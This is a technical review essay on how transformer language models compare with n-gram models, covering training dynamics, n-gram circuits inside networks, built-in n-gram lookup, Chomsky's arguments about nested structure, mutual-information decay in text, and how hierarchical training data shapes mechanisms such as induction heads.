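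On both kinds of text, the loss reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,000, and then fell again. One would expect this rise if the models were starting to use longer contexts, which are misleading in this kind of text. The rise is better evidence than a correlation because the longer contexts contain no useful information that could hide the effect. On trigram and 4-gram text the loss never rose, although on trigram text it levelled off around the same time.

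Late in training, the loss of the 12-billion-parameter model decreased from the start of each sequence to the end. This suggests that the later fall occurred because the model was estimating the statistics from the sequence itself, as transformers do with in-context Markov chains, and not because it had gone back to predicting from stored word frequencies. For bigram text, the decrease within sequences appeared only after step 8,000. In the smallest models, the loss eventually rose again.

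### Larger models move further away

Several studies from 2026 compare models of different sizes with n-grams. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* compared Pythia's rankings of possible next words with rankings from Wikipedia 5-grams, using sentences that people had also completed. The rank correlation fell from 0.57 for the model with 70 million parameters to 0.44 for the one with 2.8 billion.

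*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) replaced the models' attention for the 1,000 most common token types, which made up about 65% of the text, with averages measured over many contexts. Early in training, after 0.13 billion tokens for Pythia and 0.63 billion for OLMo-2, another family of open models, the replacement barely changed the loss. By the end of the measured period, the gap in loss had grown to 2.49 nats for Pythia-1.4B, 2.81 for Pythia-12B and 2.66 for OLMo-2-7B.

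This is strong evidence that the specific context hardly matters at first and matters a great deal later. It doesn't show how much context the models need, since even a trigram prediction depends on a particular earlier token. Averaging may also cause some of the late gap by disrupting the later parts of the network, which never received averaged inputs during training.

As a model departs from n-grams, it gets better at predicting text but worse at predicting people's reading times. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, used eye-tracking data from 470 people who read 55 short passages. Unigram and bigram probabilities correlated more strongly with reading times than those of longer n-grams did. Pythia's probabilities fitted reading times best around training step 1,000, roughly when they most resembled n-grams. The proposed explanation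 is that readers' eyes often move on before the brain has fully processed the preceding context.

The largest model in these tests has 12 billion parameters. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) follows OLMo-2 models with up to 32 billion parameters through training, but it studies specific questions, such as which of two countries is larger, rather than next-token prediction in general. In its controlled experiments, the very uneven frequency of names in the training text caused models to go through a phase of answering based on how often the names occurred.

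### Fitting a rule to each prediction

The correlation studies compare a network with an n-gram model chosen in advance. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, instead asked whether any of several hundred rules would match a given prediction. Each rule uses up to seven tokens of context, and can keep a token, drop it, or replace it with a wildcard that matches any token. For the context "the small dog", one rule counts what followed exactly these three words in the training text. Another drops "small" and counts what followed "the dog". A third replaces "small" with a wildcard and counts what followed "the", any one token, and "dog".

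For every prediction, Nguyen selected the rule whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's. The selected rule and the transformer had the same most likely next token in 79% of cases for a 160-million-parameter model trained on TinyStories, and in 68% for a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on Wikipedia.

These figures depend heavily on selecting the rule after seeing the transformer's answer. Suppose the transformer's first choice is "play", and one rule also predicts "play" while all the others predict "sleep". The method will probably select the rule that predicts "play" and record a match, but it couldn't have predicted the transformer's answer, because it doesn't indicate beforehand which rule to use. Adding rules also makes a match more likely. Nguyen himself points out the extreme case, in which a set with one rule for every token in the vocabulary, each predicting only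 that token, would always produce a match.

The results for smaller sets of rules show how much the choice contributes:

| Rules available, with up to 7 tokens of context | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed rule: use the longest context that occurs in the training text | 57% | 44% |
| Closest rule that keeps only the most recent tokens, without gaps | 65% | 53% |
| Closest rule that may also drop tokens | 71% | 59% |
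| Closest rule that may also use wildcards | 79% | 68% |

Only the first row works as a prediction, and its figures are more than 20 percentage points below those in the last row. Its rule is also fairly crude, and a better classical method, such as Kneser–Ney smoothing, might match the transformer more often. The share of the transformer's predictions that n-grams can match in advance may therefore be higher than the first row's 57% and 44%, but the last row's 79% and 68% don't measure that share.

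Nguyen argues against a purely trivial explanation because the selected rules also came closer to the transformer's whole distribution as the set grew. On TinyStories, the average distance between the selected rule's probabilities and the transformer's, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.47 with the fixed rule to 0.27 with the full set. This rules out the extreme case above, since a rule that predicts a single token with certainty is usually far from the transformer's distribution. However, adding rules can never increase the smallest distance, so some of the improvement would happen with any additional rules. Choosing among the same number of rules built from unrelated contexts would show how much of the improvement comes from simply having more rules.

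Model size made little difference to how well the rules matched on TinyStories. Models with 160 million, 420 million and 1.4 billion parameters all matched the closest rule in about 79% of cases, even though the largest had a clearly lower loss. This can be compatible with the finding that larger models move away from n-grams, because that finding comes from comparing them with a fixed unigram or bigram model. Here the closest rule is chosen from hundreds, so the choice can change as the model improves.

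Nguyen says the result describes the predictions but does not explain them. When five transformers trained on the same data in different orders gave similar predictions for a context, an n-gram rule usually fitted those predictions well, even if the context was rare. Agreement between the models therefore helps to predict whether some rule will fit, but not which one.

### N-gram circuits inside trained models

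Agreement between predictions cannot show how a network computes them, so other researchers have looked for n-grams in the weights. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) searched for small sets of weights that predict like a bigram model on their own. They used an optimisation method to choose which of a trained model's weights to keep at their original values, and set the rest to zero. In models with up to about 1 billion parameters, roughly 10 million weights were enough for a correlation above 0.95 with bigram log-probabilities. In Pythia-1B, a subnetwork with 0.17% of the weights reached 0.959, while the best subnetwork reached 0.987 and the full model only 0.632.

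Most of these weights were in feed-forward networks, with the largest share in the first layer. The counts exclude the embeddings and the output matrix, which the researchers left intact. These two matrices can store a good part of a bigram table by themselves, as the transformer with no layers shows.

The selected weights are important to the full model. Removing them increased the loss about as much as removing a slightly larger set chosen to reproduce the full model as well as possible. Without the selected weights, the models repeated one frequent token, while removing the same number of random weights from the same parts of the network had almost no effect. The selected weights may do more than make bigram predictions in the full model, since other computations may depend on them. The search also found bigram subnetworks in untrained models with random weights, although the correlations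 were lower, so to some extent the method builds a bigram predictor out of whatever weights are available.

In Pythia-1B, the subnetworks matched bigrams best around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model's bigram correlation peaked. They were still present at the end of training, when the correlation for a subnetwork of 500,000 weights was 0.919, down from 0.949 at step 4,000. This suggests that a model mostly keeps its bigram statistics and adds other computations to them, which would explain why its overall predictions move away from bigrams.

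Individual neurons can also respond to particular n-grams. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) identified such neurons in OPT, a family of language models from Meta. Larger models had more of them, and the difference was greater for bigrams and trigrams than for single tokens. The neurons in each layer mostly covered n-grams that earlier layers did not. Yet larger models' predictions resemble those of low-order n-gram models less. Both can be true because a large model can combine what it has stored about an n-gram with a lot of other information.

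In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) traced how Pythia-70M completes common German trigrams. One neuron is active when the text is German. Neurons in later layers recognise the beginnings of these trigrams and raise the probability of the right ending, but only if the German neuron is active. The prediction therefore depends on the language of the passage as well as the last two tokens, whereas a trigram model uses only the last two tokens.

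Both parts of this circuit formed quickly and at about the same time, around checkpoint 10, but they worked separately at first. To measure the connection, the researchers fixed the German neuron's activation at its average value for English text. This raised the loss on German text by 0.4% at checkpoint 20 and by more than 10% at checkpoint 100. By the end of training, it more than doubled the loss on the selected trigrams. The connection grew gradually, contrary to earlier suggestions that circuits form in sudden jumps.

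Connecting the parts hardly improved the trigram predictions, so it is unclear why the connection formed. Quirke and colleagues speculate that it stops the trigram neurons from responding to unrelated text in other languages. They chose 189 trigrams for which the German neuron mattered a lot, so their results don't show how common such circuits are, and they studied only this one small model.

### Building n-gram lookup into a model

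If in-context n-gram statistics matter for real text, a model with a built-in way to compute them should predict better. Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *In-Context Language Learning*. They first trained transformers on artificial languages, with a different language in each prompt. Small networks of hidden states generated these languages, so an n-gram model would not give the exact probabilities. The transformers still developed induction heads that matched two tokens of context. On a scale from 0 to 1, a 12-layer transformer's predictions were on average 0.36 away from the true probabilities, but only 0.16 away from the predictions of a small neural network given only n-gram frequencies from the prompt.

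The team then built similar heads into models for real text. These match the last one, two or three tokens. Their attention pattern is fixed, and training only determines how the network uses the result. The researchers replaced two layers of each model with sets of three such heads, one for each length, and kept the number of parameters the same. All models had 340 million parameters and trained on 7 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a large collection of mostly web text:

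| Model | Perplexity without built-in heads | With built-in heads |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 16.96 | 15.82 |
| RetNet | 16.55 | 15.86 |
| GLA | 15.65 | 15.24 |

RetNet and GLA replace standard attention with operations that need less computation. The transformer's perplexity fell by 6.7%, or about 0.10 bits per token. Most of GLA's improvement came from the longer matches, since a version whose heads all matched a single token only reached a perplexity of 15.54.

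This result is the most direct evidence that a mechanism from the synthetic experiments helps on real text. It also implies that an ordinary transformer of this size had not fully learned to look up n-grams in its context, although the experiment doesn't show how much it relied on them. A larger model with more training might learn the same heads without help, and building them in would then help less.

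*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested built-in n-grams on a much larger scale, but with a table stored in the weights instead of a search through the prompt. Its system, Engram, uses the last few tokens to look up trained entries in a large table. The table is too small to give every possible n-gram its own entry, so a fixed formula assigns n-grams to entries, and unrelated ones sometimes share an entry. A gate then compares the retrieved information with the network's current representation of the context and suppresses it if the two don't fit.

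The researchers compared a 27-billion-parameter model containing Engram with one of the same size that used the same amount of computation. Engram raised the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 3.4 points, and the score on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, by 5.0 points. The larger gain in reasoning is surprising because Engram is a lookup table. Analyses of the network suggest that, with the table, the early layers no longer have to recognise names and set phrases, which leaves more layers for other work. Several newer models have similar components. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) describes Engram layers in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and *NGM* (2026) lists Qwen3.8-Flash-Next among the models that use gated n-gram tables.

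Cheng and colleagues also measured how much of a network such a table can replace. Their models contain many specialised subnetworks, called experts, only a few of which are active for each token. Keeping the total size and computation fixed, they removed some experts and gave their parameters to the table. In a model with about 10 billion parameters, the loss was 1.7248 without a table and 1.7109 at the best setting, where the table had about a fifth of the parameters that could go to either the table or the experts. The advantage disappeared when the table's share reached about 60%, and larger tables made the model worse than one with no table.

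## Which properties of natural language do n-gram models miss?

N-gram tables can do only part of a language model's work because they leave out much of the structure of language. Clauses can contain other clauses, and words that depend on each other can be far apart. People also apply what they know about one word to similar words, whereas a plain n-gram table treats all words as unrelated.

### Sentences inside sentences

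In 1956, Chomsky argued in *Three Models for the Description of Language* that no machine with a fixed number of states can produce all the sentences of English and nothing else. Such a machine, called a finite-state grammar, produces a word each time it moves from one state to the next. The words it can produce next depend only on its current state. An n-gram model is a special case with one state for each context of n−1 words.

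The argument uses sentence frames such as "if … then …" and "either … or …", where the opening word requires a matching closing word later. Any sentence can fill the gaps, including another such frame, so a speaker can start with several opening words in a row and must then supply the closing words in reverse order. With m opening words, each "if" or "either", there are 2^m possible beginnings, and each requires a different series of closing words. If two beginnings led to the same state, the machine would allow the same continuations after both, and some of these would be wrong. It therefore needs at least 2^m states. English grammar sets no limit on m, so no finite number of states is enough.

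Chomsky's alternative was a grammar of rewriting rules, such as one that replaces "sentence" with a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. A probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG) adds probabilities to such rules. It has hidden symbols, which never appear in the finished text, and visible ones, which do. Each rule replaces one hidden symbol with a string of symbols, whatever its neighbours are, and the probabilities of all the rules for the same hidden symbol add up to 1. Here is a small PCFG with one hidden symbol, S:

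| Rule | Probability |
|---|---|
| S → if S then S | 0.2 |
| S → either S or S | 0.2 |
| S → it rains | 0.3 |
| S → it snows | 0.3 |

The grammar produces "if either it rains or it snows then it rains" by applying the first rule, applying the second rule to the first of the two new S symbols, and then filling in three simple clauses. The probability of the sentence is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.00108.

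No n-gram model can reproduce this grammar. The next word must be "or" after "either if it rains then it snows", but "then" after "if if it rains then it snows". These beginnings differ only in their first word, and a 7-gram model uses only the last six words, so it makes the same prediction for both. An 8-gram model can distinguish them, but it fails when a longer clause replaces "it snows", and for every n there is a clause long enough to cause the same failure.

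### Does it matter if people rarely nest deeply?

Sentences with a lot of nesting are hard to understand. "The book that the student that the teacher praised lost was old" has only two clauses inside the main one, yet most readers have to reread it. Cotterell and colleagues distinguish competence, which covers everything the grammar allows, from performance, which is how people actually use the language. In practice, people rarely nest clauses more than three deep. *The Importance of Category Labels in Grammar Induction with Child-directed Utterances* (2020) provides some evidence that a description of real speech should include this limit. In English, Mandarin and German, the grammars a program inferred from speech addressed to children were more accurate with nesting capped at three levels than with no cap.

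A cap on nesting depth removes the mathematical objection to finite-state grammars. If at most three closing words can be pending at once in the small grammar above, there are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 possible combinations of pending words, and a machine can have a separate set of states for each. Chomsky replied that such a machine would be too complex to be useful. Its complexity depends on the number of kinds of dependency. With 50 kinds instead of two, there are 127,551 combinations, while a context-free grammar needs only about one rule for each kind.

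But the cap does not help n-gram models, because shallow nesting can still span any number of words. In "either if it rains then if it rains then if it rains then it snows", at most two closing words are ever pending, but the "or" that must come next depends on the first word. Chomsky gives a simpler example, a three-state machine that produces any number of b's between two a's or between two c's, so the last letter always matches the first. No n-gram model can do this, because a long enough run of b's pushes the first letter out of the context.

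Human language has many dependencies of this shallow but distant kind, according to *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (2020), which models them with several types of brackets nested up to a fixed depth. Even some defenders of finite-state grammars rule out n-grams. Kornai, in *Natural Languages and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, maintains that a finite-state machine can describe the sentences of any natural language, but that these sentences are not "locally testable", meaning that one cannot decide whether a sentence is grammatical just by checking which stretches of a fixed length occur in it. The case against n-grams therefore does not depend on the disputed claim that nesting is unlimited.

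### Distant words and missing counts

Ordinary agreement between subject and verb already causes trouble. In "The keys to the old cabinet are", the verb is plural because of "keys". A trigram model sees only "old cabinet" and will probably predict "is". The model needs n = 6 to include "keys", and every additional modifier requires a larger n:

| Words before the verb | Smallest n that includes "keys" | Table entries with 50,000 tokens |
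|---|---|---|
| The keys | 2 | 2.5 × 10^9 |
| The keys to the cabinet | 5 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| The keys to the old cabinet | 6 | 1.6 × 10^28 |
| The keys to the old cabinet in the hall | 9 | 2.0 × 10^42 |

Even the trigram table has 1.25 × 10^14 entries, or 25 for every token in a 5-trillion-token corpus. For longer contexts, most entries will have a count of zero no matter how much text we collect.

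Smoothing helps little here because, when the full context has never occurred, the usual methods rely on shorter contexts, which drop the earliest words first. In this example, those words include "keys", the only word that determines the form of the verb. The table also has separate rows for "keys to the old cabinet" and "keys to the new cabinet", so examples of one don't improve the prediction for the other. As *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) points out, relative clauses vary in length, so the subject can be at many different distances from its verb. A single rule that links the verb to the head noun of its subject covers all these distances.

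### How quickly the past loses its influence

Arguments about agreement require some knowledge of grammar. Lin and Tegmark (2017), in *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics*, propose a test that needs only the text. It uses mutual information, which measures how much one symbol reveals about another:

I(X, Y) = Σ P(a, b) log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

The sum runs over all pairs of symbols a and b. The mutual information is zero if X and Y are independent. Lin and Tegmark prove that in a Markov chain it falls exponentially as the distance between the two symbols grows. The proof has four main steps:

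1. Write the transition table as a matrix M, whose entry M_ba is the probability that b follows a. The probability of finding b exactly τ steps after a is then the corresponding entry of M^τ, the matrix multiplied by itself τ times.
2. The behaviour of M^τ depends on the eigenvalues of M, the factors by which M stretches or shrinks certain vectors. The largest eigenvalue is 1, and its vector contains the long-run frequencies μ of the symbols. If every state can be reached from every other and the chain has no fixed cycle, all other eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in absolute value. Multiplying M by itself raises each eigenvalue to the power τ, so at large distances only the second-largest, λ2, still matters. The probability of b at distance τ after a is approximately μ_b + λ2^τ × A_ba, where A_ba does not depend on τ.
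3. Since log x is never greater than x − 1, the mutual information in nats is at most I_R = Σ P(a, b)² / (P(a) P(b)) − 1.
4. Insert P(a, b) = μ_a × (μ_b + λ2^τ × A_ba) into this formula. The terms proportional to λ2^τ cancel because the deviations A_ba add up to zero over all b. What remains is I_R ≈ C × λ2^(2τ), where C is a constant.

(Lin and Tegmark say that I and I_R become equal at large distances. In fact, I approaches half of I_R, but the rate of decay is the same.)

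An n-gram model with a longer context is also covered, because we can treat each context as a single state. Hidden Markov models, in which an unseen Markov chain produces the visible symbols, are covered too.

In a PCFG, mutual information can fall much more slowly. Lin and Tegmark's basic example starts with one symbol and replaces it with q new symbols, then replaces each of these with q more, and so on. The result is a tree with the finished text at the bottom. Each step down the tree works like one step of a Markov chain, so the mutual information between two symbols falls exponentially with the number of steps along the path that connects them through their nearest common ancestor. But symbols at distance τ in the text usually have a common ancestor only about log_q τ levels up, so the path has about 2 log_q τ steps. The mutual information is therefore roughly proportional to

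|λ2|^(4 log_q τ) = τ^(4 log_q |λ2|)

The exponent on the right is a negative constant, so this is a power law. Suppose there are two symbols, and that each symbol in the chain, or each new symbol in the tree, matches the one it comes from with probability 0.9. Then λ2 is 0.8. For a tree with q = 2, taking the most closely related pair of symbols at each distance, the figures are:

| Distance in the text | Steps in the chain | Mutual information, chain (bits) | Steps in the tree | Mutual information, tree (bits) |
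|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.53 | 2 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.020 | 8 | 0.020 |
| 64 | 64 | 3 × 10^−13 | 14 | 0.0014 |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 2 × 10^−199 | 22 | 0.00004 |

Doubling the distance multiplies the tree's mutual information by about 0.41, whereas in the chain it doubles the number of steps. Not every PCFG produces a power law, because finite-state grammars are also PCFGs and their mutual information falls exponentially.

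### What real text looks like

Lin and Tegmark measured the mutual information between characters in samples of English Wikipedia, French text and articles from the magazine *Slate*. In all three, it fell roughly as a power law with the distance between the characters. They also generated text with two models trained on the Wikipedia sample, an LSTM (a type of neural network common before transformers) and a Markov model that predicted two characters from the previous two. The Markov model had about a thousand times as many parameters, but at distances of about five characters or more, its text had less than a fifth as much mutual information as the LSTM's. At long distances, the LSTM's text also had less mutual information than real text.

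Some of this long-range information has little to do with sentence structure. Lin and Tegmark note that most of it seems to come from poems in the French sample and from HTML-like markup in the Wikipedia sample. Books provide better evidence. In *Autocorrelations Decay in Texts and Applicability Limits of Language Models*, Mikhaylovskiy and Churilov (2023) represented words as vectors, with similar vectors for related words, and measured the average similarity of words a given distance apart. They used seven long works, including *War and Peace* and *Moby-Dick*, in up to five languages. A power law fitted better than an exponential for every text except a French translation of the *Iliad*. With one of their two methods, the average error for the English *Don Quixote*, at distances of up to 40,000 words, was 20% for the power law and 66% for the exponential.

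Nested clauses cannot explain similarities at a distance of 40,000 words, because no sentence is that long. Mikhaylovskiy and Churilov mention an earlier proposal that slow changes in vocabulary cause these similarities, as when a novel moves from a battle to a ballroom. A book's chapters and scenes may also form a hierarchy, but a power law alone does not prove that a grammar-like tree produced the text.

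The measurements do not rule out every Markov chain either. A chain with many states combines many exponentials with different rates, and over a limited range their sum can look like a power law. Lin and Tegmark accept this, but calculate how large a table would have to be to store the whole recent past. With only four symbols and a context of 1,000, it would need about 10^602 entries, while the observable universe has about 10^78 atoms. So the power law is good evidence against any n-gram table that someone could build.

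### What one word says about another

Chomsky's most famous example is "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is nonsense but grammatical, while the same words in reverse order, "furiously sleep ideas green colorless", are ungrammatical. He assumed that no two adjacent words of the grammatical sentence had ever occurred together. If so, an unsmoothed bigram model would give both sequences a probability of zero. Increasing n makes this worse, because the model then gives zero probability to more of the grammatical sentences it hasn't seen.

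The underlying problem is that a plain table has no word categories. English speakers can tell that "green ideas" is an adjective followed by a noun, like thousands of phrases they have heard. In a bigram table, the entry for "green ideas" has no connection to the entries for "green apples" and "new ideas".

Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, showed that a statistical model can handle Chomsky's example if it groups words into classes. Smoothing alone would already avoid the zeros. Pereira used a bigram model with a hidden class c between the current word x and the next word y:

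P(y | x) = Σ P(c | x) × P(y | c)

The sum runs over all classes. Suppose that "green" leads to one class with probability 0.5, and that "ideas" makes up 0.002 of the words this class produces. The model then gives "ideas" a probability of at least 0.001 after "green", even if the two words never occurred together. Training fits the classes to make the training text as probable as possible, so nobody has to label them. With 16 classes and a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the model has about 1.6 million probabilities instead of the 2.5 billion in a full bigram table.

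Pereira trained a model with 16 classes on newspaper text, and it made "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" about 200,000 times as probable as the same words in reverse order. A trigram model also favors the grammatical sentence, but Sprouse and colleagues report a factor of only about 38. Both results contradict Chomsky's claim that no such model could distinguish the two sequences.

It does not make probability a measure of grammaticality. The two sequences contain the same words, so differences in word frequency cancel out. In other comparisons, a grammatical sentence with rare words can easily be less probable than an ungrammatical string of common ones. Pereira's model also uses only one word of context. After "the keys to the old cabinet" it would probably predict a singular verb, because it shares information between similar words but cannot look back to "keys".

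People generalise beyond the word pairs they have encountered. In an experiment in *Colorless Green Ideas Sleep Furiously Revisited* (Reali, Dale and Christiansen, 2005), participants learned an artificial grammar and then recognised grammatical sequences made up of pairs that had never occurred in training, so counts of adjacent pairs could not have helped them.

### Building larger units and categories

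Abstraction can also apply to whole phrases. In "the man who lives next door left", the word "he" could replace the first six words. A model with fixed contexts cannot treat a phrase as a unit or represent two phrases as playing the same role. Yüksel and colleagues say that standard n-gram models lack the hierarchical abstractions of natural language, citing two papers by the cognitive scientist Shuchen Wu and others.

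The earlier paper, *Learning Structure from the Ground up* (Wu, Éltető and colleagues, 2022), is about chunks, which are sequences that a learner treats as a single unit. Its model starts with single symbols and counts how often each unit follows each other unit. When a statistical test indicates that two neighbouring units depend on each other, the model joins them into a new chunk. It then reads the sequence again, using the longest chunks that fit, and looks for dependencies between those. For example, it might join "D" and "F" into "DF", which might later become part of "DFJK". For sequences that really consist of such chunks, an idealised version of the model is guaranteed to recover the whole hierarchy given enough data. The model also learned from less data than a small recurrent neural network, and its advantage grew with the depth of the hierarchy.

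Chunks alone do not provide categories, since "the red car" and "the blue car" remain different chunks. *Building, Reusing, and Generalizing Abstract Representations from Concrete Sequences* (Wu, Dayan and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds variables. If two chunks occur between the same neighbours, the model groups them under one variable, which can become part of a larger chunk. For example, it could combine "the red car" and "the blue car" into the pattern "the X car", where X stands for "red" or "blue". The model with variables gave a higher probability than the chunk-only model to short samples of English from four sources, including conversations with children and film subtitles.

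The researchers also tested whether people use such patterns by asking 112 participants to memorise sequences of 12 colours. One group saw the same sequence in all 40 training trials. For the other group, three of the positions varied at random between three colours. Both groups then memorised a new sequence that kept only the variable positions from training. The group that had trained with variable positions recalled it faster.

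Both of Wu's models showed the same advantage, but a model that learned only the transitions between neighbouring colours, in effect a bigram model, did not. Neither did the language models tested, GPT-2 and several versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. These language models are now old, and the result may not hold for current ones. The experiment also does not show that variables are necessary, because the model that used only chunks showed the advantage too.

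These papers support the claim that people and some simple algorithms benefit from hierarchical units in artificial sequences. They do not measure how much the lack of such units hurts an n-gram model's performance on real text. The model with variables cannot represent two chunks that depend on each other across a varying number of other chunks, as a subject and its verb do in agreement.

### Is a large language model just a very long n-gram model?

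One objection to this comparison is that a large language model's next token also depends on a limited number of previous ones, because its context window is finite. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat et al., 2024) proves that any such model is equivalent to a Markov chain whose states are all the sequences of tokens that fit in the window. At each step the model adds a token to the current sequence and, if the window is already full, drops the oldest one. With a vocabulary of two tokens and a window of three, there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. If the current state is 010 and the model produces a 1, the next state is 101.

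The proof is correct, and it applies to any model that predicts from a fixed window, whatever its architecture, unless the model can also store notes outside the window and reread them later. Large language models therefore share some limits of n-gram models. A fixed-window model without such notes cannot match a closing word to an opening word that has left its window, and the mutual information in its generated text must eventually fall exponentially.

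However, "eventually" can be a very long time. Zekri and colleagues give an upper bound on how far the chain can be from its long-run behaviour after a given number of tokens. The bound depends on the smallest probability of getting from one full window to any other in as many steps as the window has tokens. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has about 10^9628 possible full windows, so this probability is at most about 10^−9628. The bound therefore guarantees nothing until the model has generated more than 10^9600 tokens.

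The equivalence also doesn't explain how a model obtains its probabilities. As a Markov chain, GPT-3 has about 10^9632 possible transitions. Zekri and colleagues compare this with its 5 × 10^11 training tokens, which cover practically none of them. A counting model with the same window would almost never find its current context in the training text. GPT-3 instead computes a prediction for every context from 175 billion parameters. By the capacity bound given earlier, that many parameters can match arbitrary, unrelated distributions for at most about 3.5 million contexts. Its predictions for all other contexts depend on the same parameters, so they cannot be set independently.

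As with the synthetic tables whose rows follow a common formula, this sharing lets a language model make sensible predictions for contexts it has never seen. Sparsity and the lack of abstraction are therefore problems of plain tables, and a Markov chain can avoid them if its probabilities come from shared parameters. So a transformer's failure to learn a large table of unrelated rows is weak evidence about how it handles long contexts in real language.

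## What do transformers learn from hierarchical data that n-gram data do not teach?

Transformers trained on text generated by a grammar learn to track phrases and the hidden symbols behind them. N-gram text cannot teach this because it has no phrases. Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) make the stronger claim in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* that hierarchy in the training data also produces three well-known mechanisms inside language models. Other experiments contradict this claim for at least one of the mechanisms, the induction head, which seems to form when each text has regularities of its own that the network cannot store in advance.

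### Three mechanisms

Rohweder and colleagues used a version of Olsson and colleagues' test on random tokens to detect induction heads. They scored each head by how much it attended to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

A function vector is a list of numbers inside the network that represents the task a prompt demonstrates. For example, after "hot: cold, big: small", some attention heads produce a vector that represents the task of giving the opposite. Adding this vector while the network processes "fast:" without any examples makes "slow" a more likely output.

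When researchers switch off one part of a network, later parts contribute more to the correct token's score, which makes up for some of the loss. This compensation, called the Hydra effect, makes it harder to measure a part's importance by removing it.

### A hidden variable shared across segments

The small experiment used sequences of 128 tokens, divided into 16 segments of eight. A program generated the hierarchical version as follows:

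1. It drew one hidden value for the whole sequence, out of four possible values.
2. For each segment, it drew a local hidden value out of 16. Each value for the whole sequence favoured a different subset of these.
3. It filled the first six positions of the segment with tokens that depended only on the local value.
4. It added a cue token, always the same one, and then an answer token that depended on both hidden values, with 80% of the weight on the value for the whole sequence.

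To predict the answer token well, a network has to work out the value for the whole sequence, and every segment provides some evidence about it. By Bayes' rule, the evidence adds up on a logarithmic scale:

log P(value | text) = log P(value) + evidence from segment 1 + evidence from segment 2 + … − constant

Suppose there are only two possible values, equally likely at first, and each segment triples the odds of the true one. Three segments then give odds of 27 to 1, or a probability of 96%. With one segment missing, the odds are still 9 to 1, or 90%. Rohweder and colleagues explain the Hydra effect by this redundancy, since a network that loses one source of evidence can still use the others.

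The flat version had the same segments and vocabulary but no hidden value for the whole sequence. The answer token came from the average of the distributions for the four values, so earlier segments contained no information about the current one.

The researchers trained ten pairs of six-layer transformers, with one model in each pair trained on hierarchical data and the other on flat data. All three mechanisms appeared in the models trained on hierarchical data, while scores for the models trained on flat data stayed near zero. The effect sizes ranged from 1.82, for compensation after removing a single head, measured at the end of training, to 4.46, for function vectors averaged over training. Each effect size is the mean difference within pairs divided by the standard deviation of that difference. The result was therefore very consistent across the ten pairs, but the effect sizes don't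 measure how large the difference was. When the researchers removed whole layers instead of single heads, the difference in compensation was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

The comparison has two weaknesses that follow from the paper's formulas, though the paper does not discuss them. First, the function-vector test adds information from earlier segments while the network predicts the last one. In the flat data, the earlier segments have no useful information to add, so a score near zero was almost guaranteed. Second, the two versions of the data match less closely than "same surface statistics" suggests. In the hierarchical data, a segment's own tokens give some information about the value for the whole sequence, which helps the network predict the answer. The flat data lack this link, so the network has less to learn even within a single segment.

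### N-gram text, grammar text and OLMo-1B

For the larger experiment, Rohweder and colleagues trained two 17-million-parameter transformers on 10 billion tokens each, one on n-gram text and the other on text from a grammar. They compared both with checkpoints of OLMo-1B, which has about a billion parameters and was trained on natural text.

In the n-gram text, the probability of token number t (counting from 0) after a given context was proportional to

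1 / (t + 1)^α

Each context had its own randomly drawn α of at least 1.2, so the contexts differed only in how steeply the probabilities fell. Token 0 was always the most likely. With the vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, token 0 had a probability of 23% for α = 1.2 and 61% for α = 2.

The grammar expanded each document into sections, paragraphs and sentences. A sentence was either a question, which began with the verb, or a statement in subject-verb-object order, which a connector could join to another statement. Each document also had its own random ranking of subjects, verbs and objects, so a word common in one document could be rare in another.

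The n-gram model developed none of the three mechanisms. In the grammar model, induction-type attention rose sharply at around step 6,000, and function vectors became much stronger from about the same point. The grammar model also showed a larger compensation effect than OLMo-1B. To save computation, the researchers did not test OLMo-1B for function vectors, so the comparison with natural text covers only induction heads and compensation.

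The researchers also tested whether the grammar model represents the structure of its sentences. A parse tree connects the words of a sentence according to the grammar rules that produced them, and two words are close in the tree if few steps separate them. The researchers fitted a linear transformation to the network's internal representations so that distances between words matched distances in the tree as closely as possible. They then rebuilt a tree from those distances. In layers 5 to 10 of 16, about 90% of the rebuilt tree's connections were correct. This structure became clear only after the network had learned which tokens the grammar allows next, at about step 4,000. The paper gives no score for an untrained network or for a simple rule such as connecting neighbouring words. Such a rule might also do fairly well on sentences this short and regular.

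### Is hierarchy the deciding factor?

Rohweder and colleagues conclude that hierarchy is necessary for the three mechanisms. Their theorems cannot support this, because they derive what a good predictor has to do on hierarchical data and leave open whether flat data can produce the same mechanisms. We know that flat data can produce induction heads, because Edelman and colleagues' two-layer transformers formed them on in-context Markov chains, which have no phrases, segments or levels. Counting the transition table drawn for each sequence as a hidden level above the tokens would reduce "hierarchy" to a hidden property of each sequence, whereas the theorems assume at least two levels of hidden variables.

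A hidden property of each sequence, rather than hierarchy, may be what matters. The two training sets in the larger experiment differed in more than their hierarchy, a problem the paper does not mention. The n-gram text used the same transition table throughout, so a network could store it and had nothing to gain from looking up earlier parts of a sequence. The grammar text had a different word ranking in each document. If the grammar has 300 objects, as its settings suggest, each has a probability of 0.3% averaged over all documents, but the most common object within a document has a probability of about 16%. In a new document, a network can identify that object only from the preceding text.

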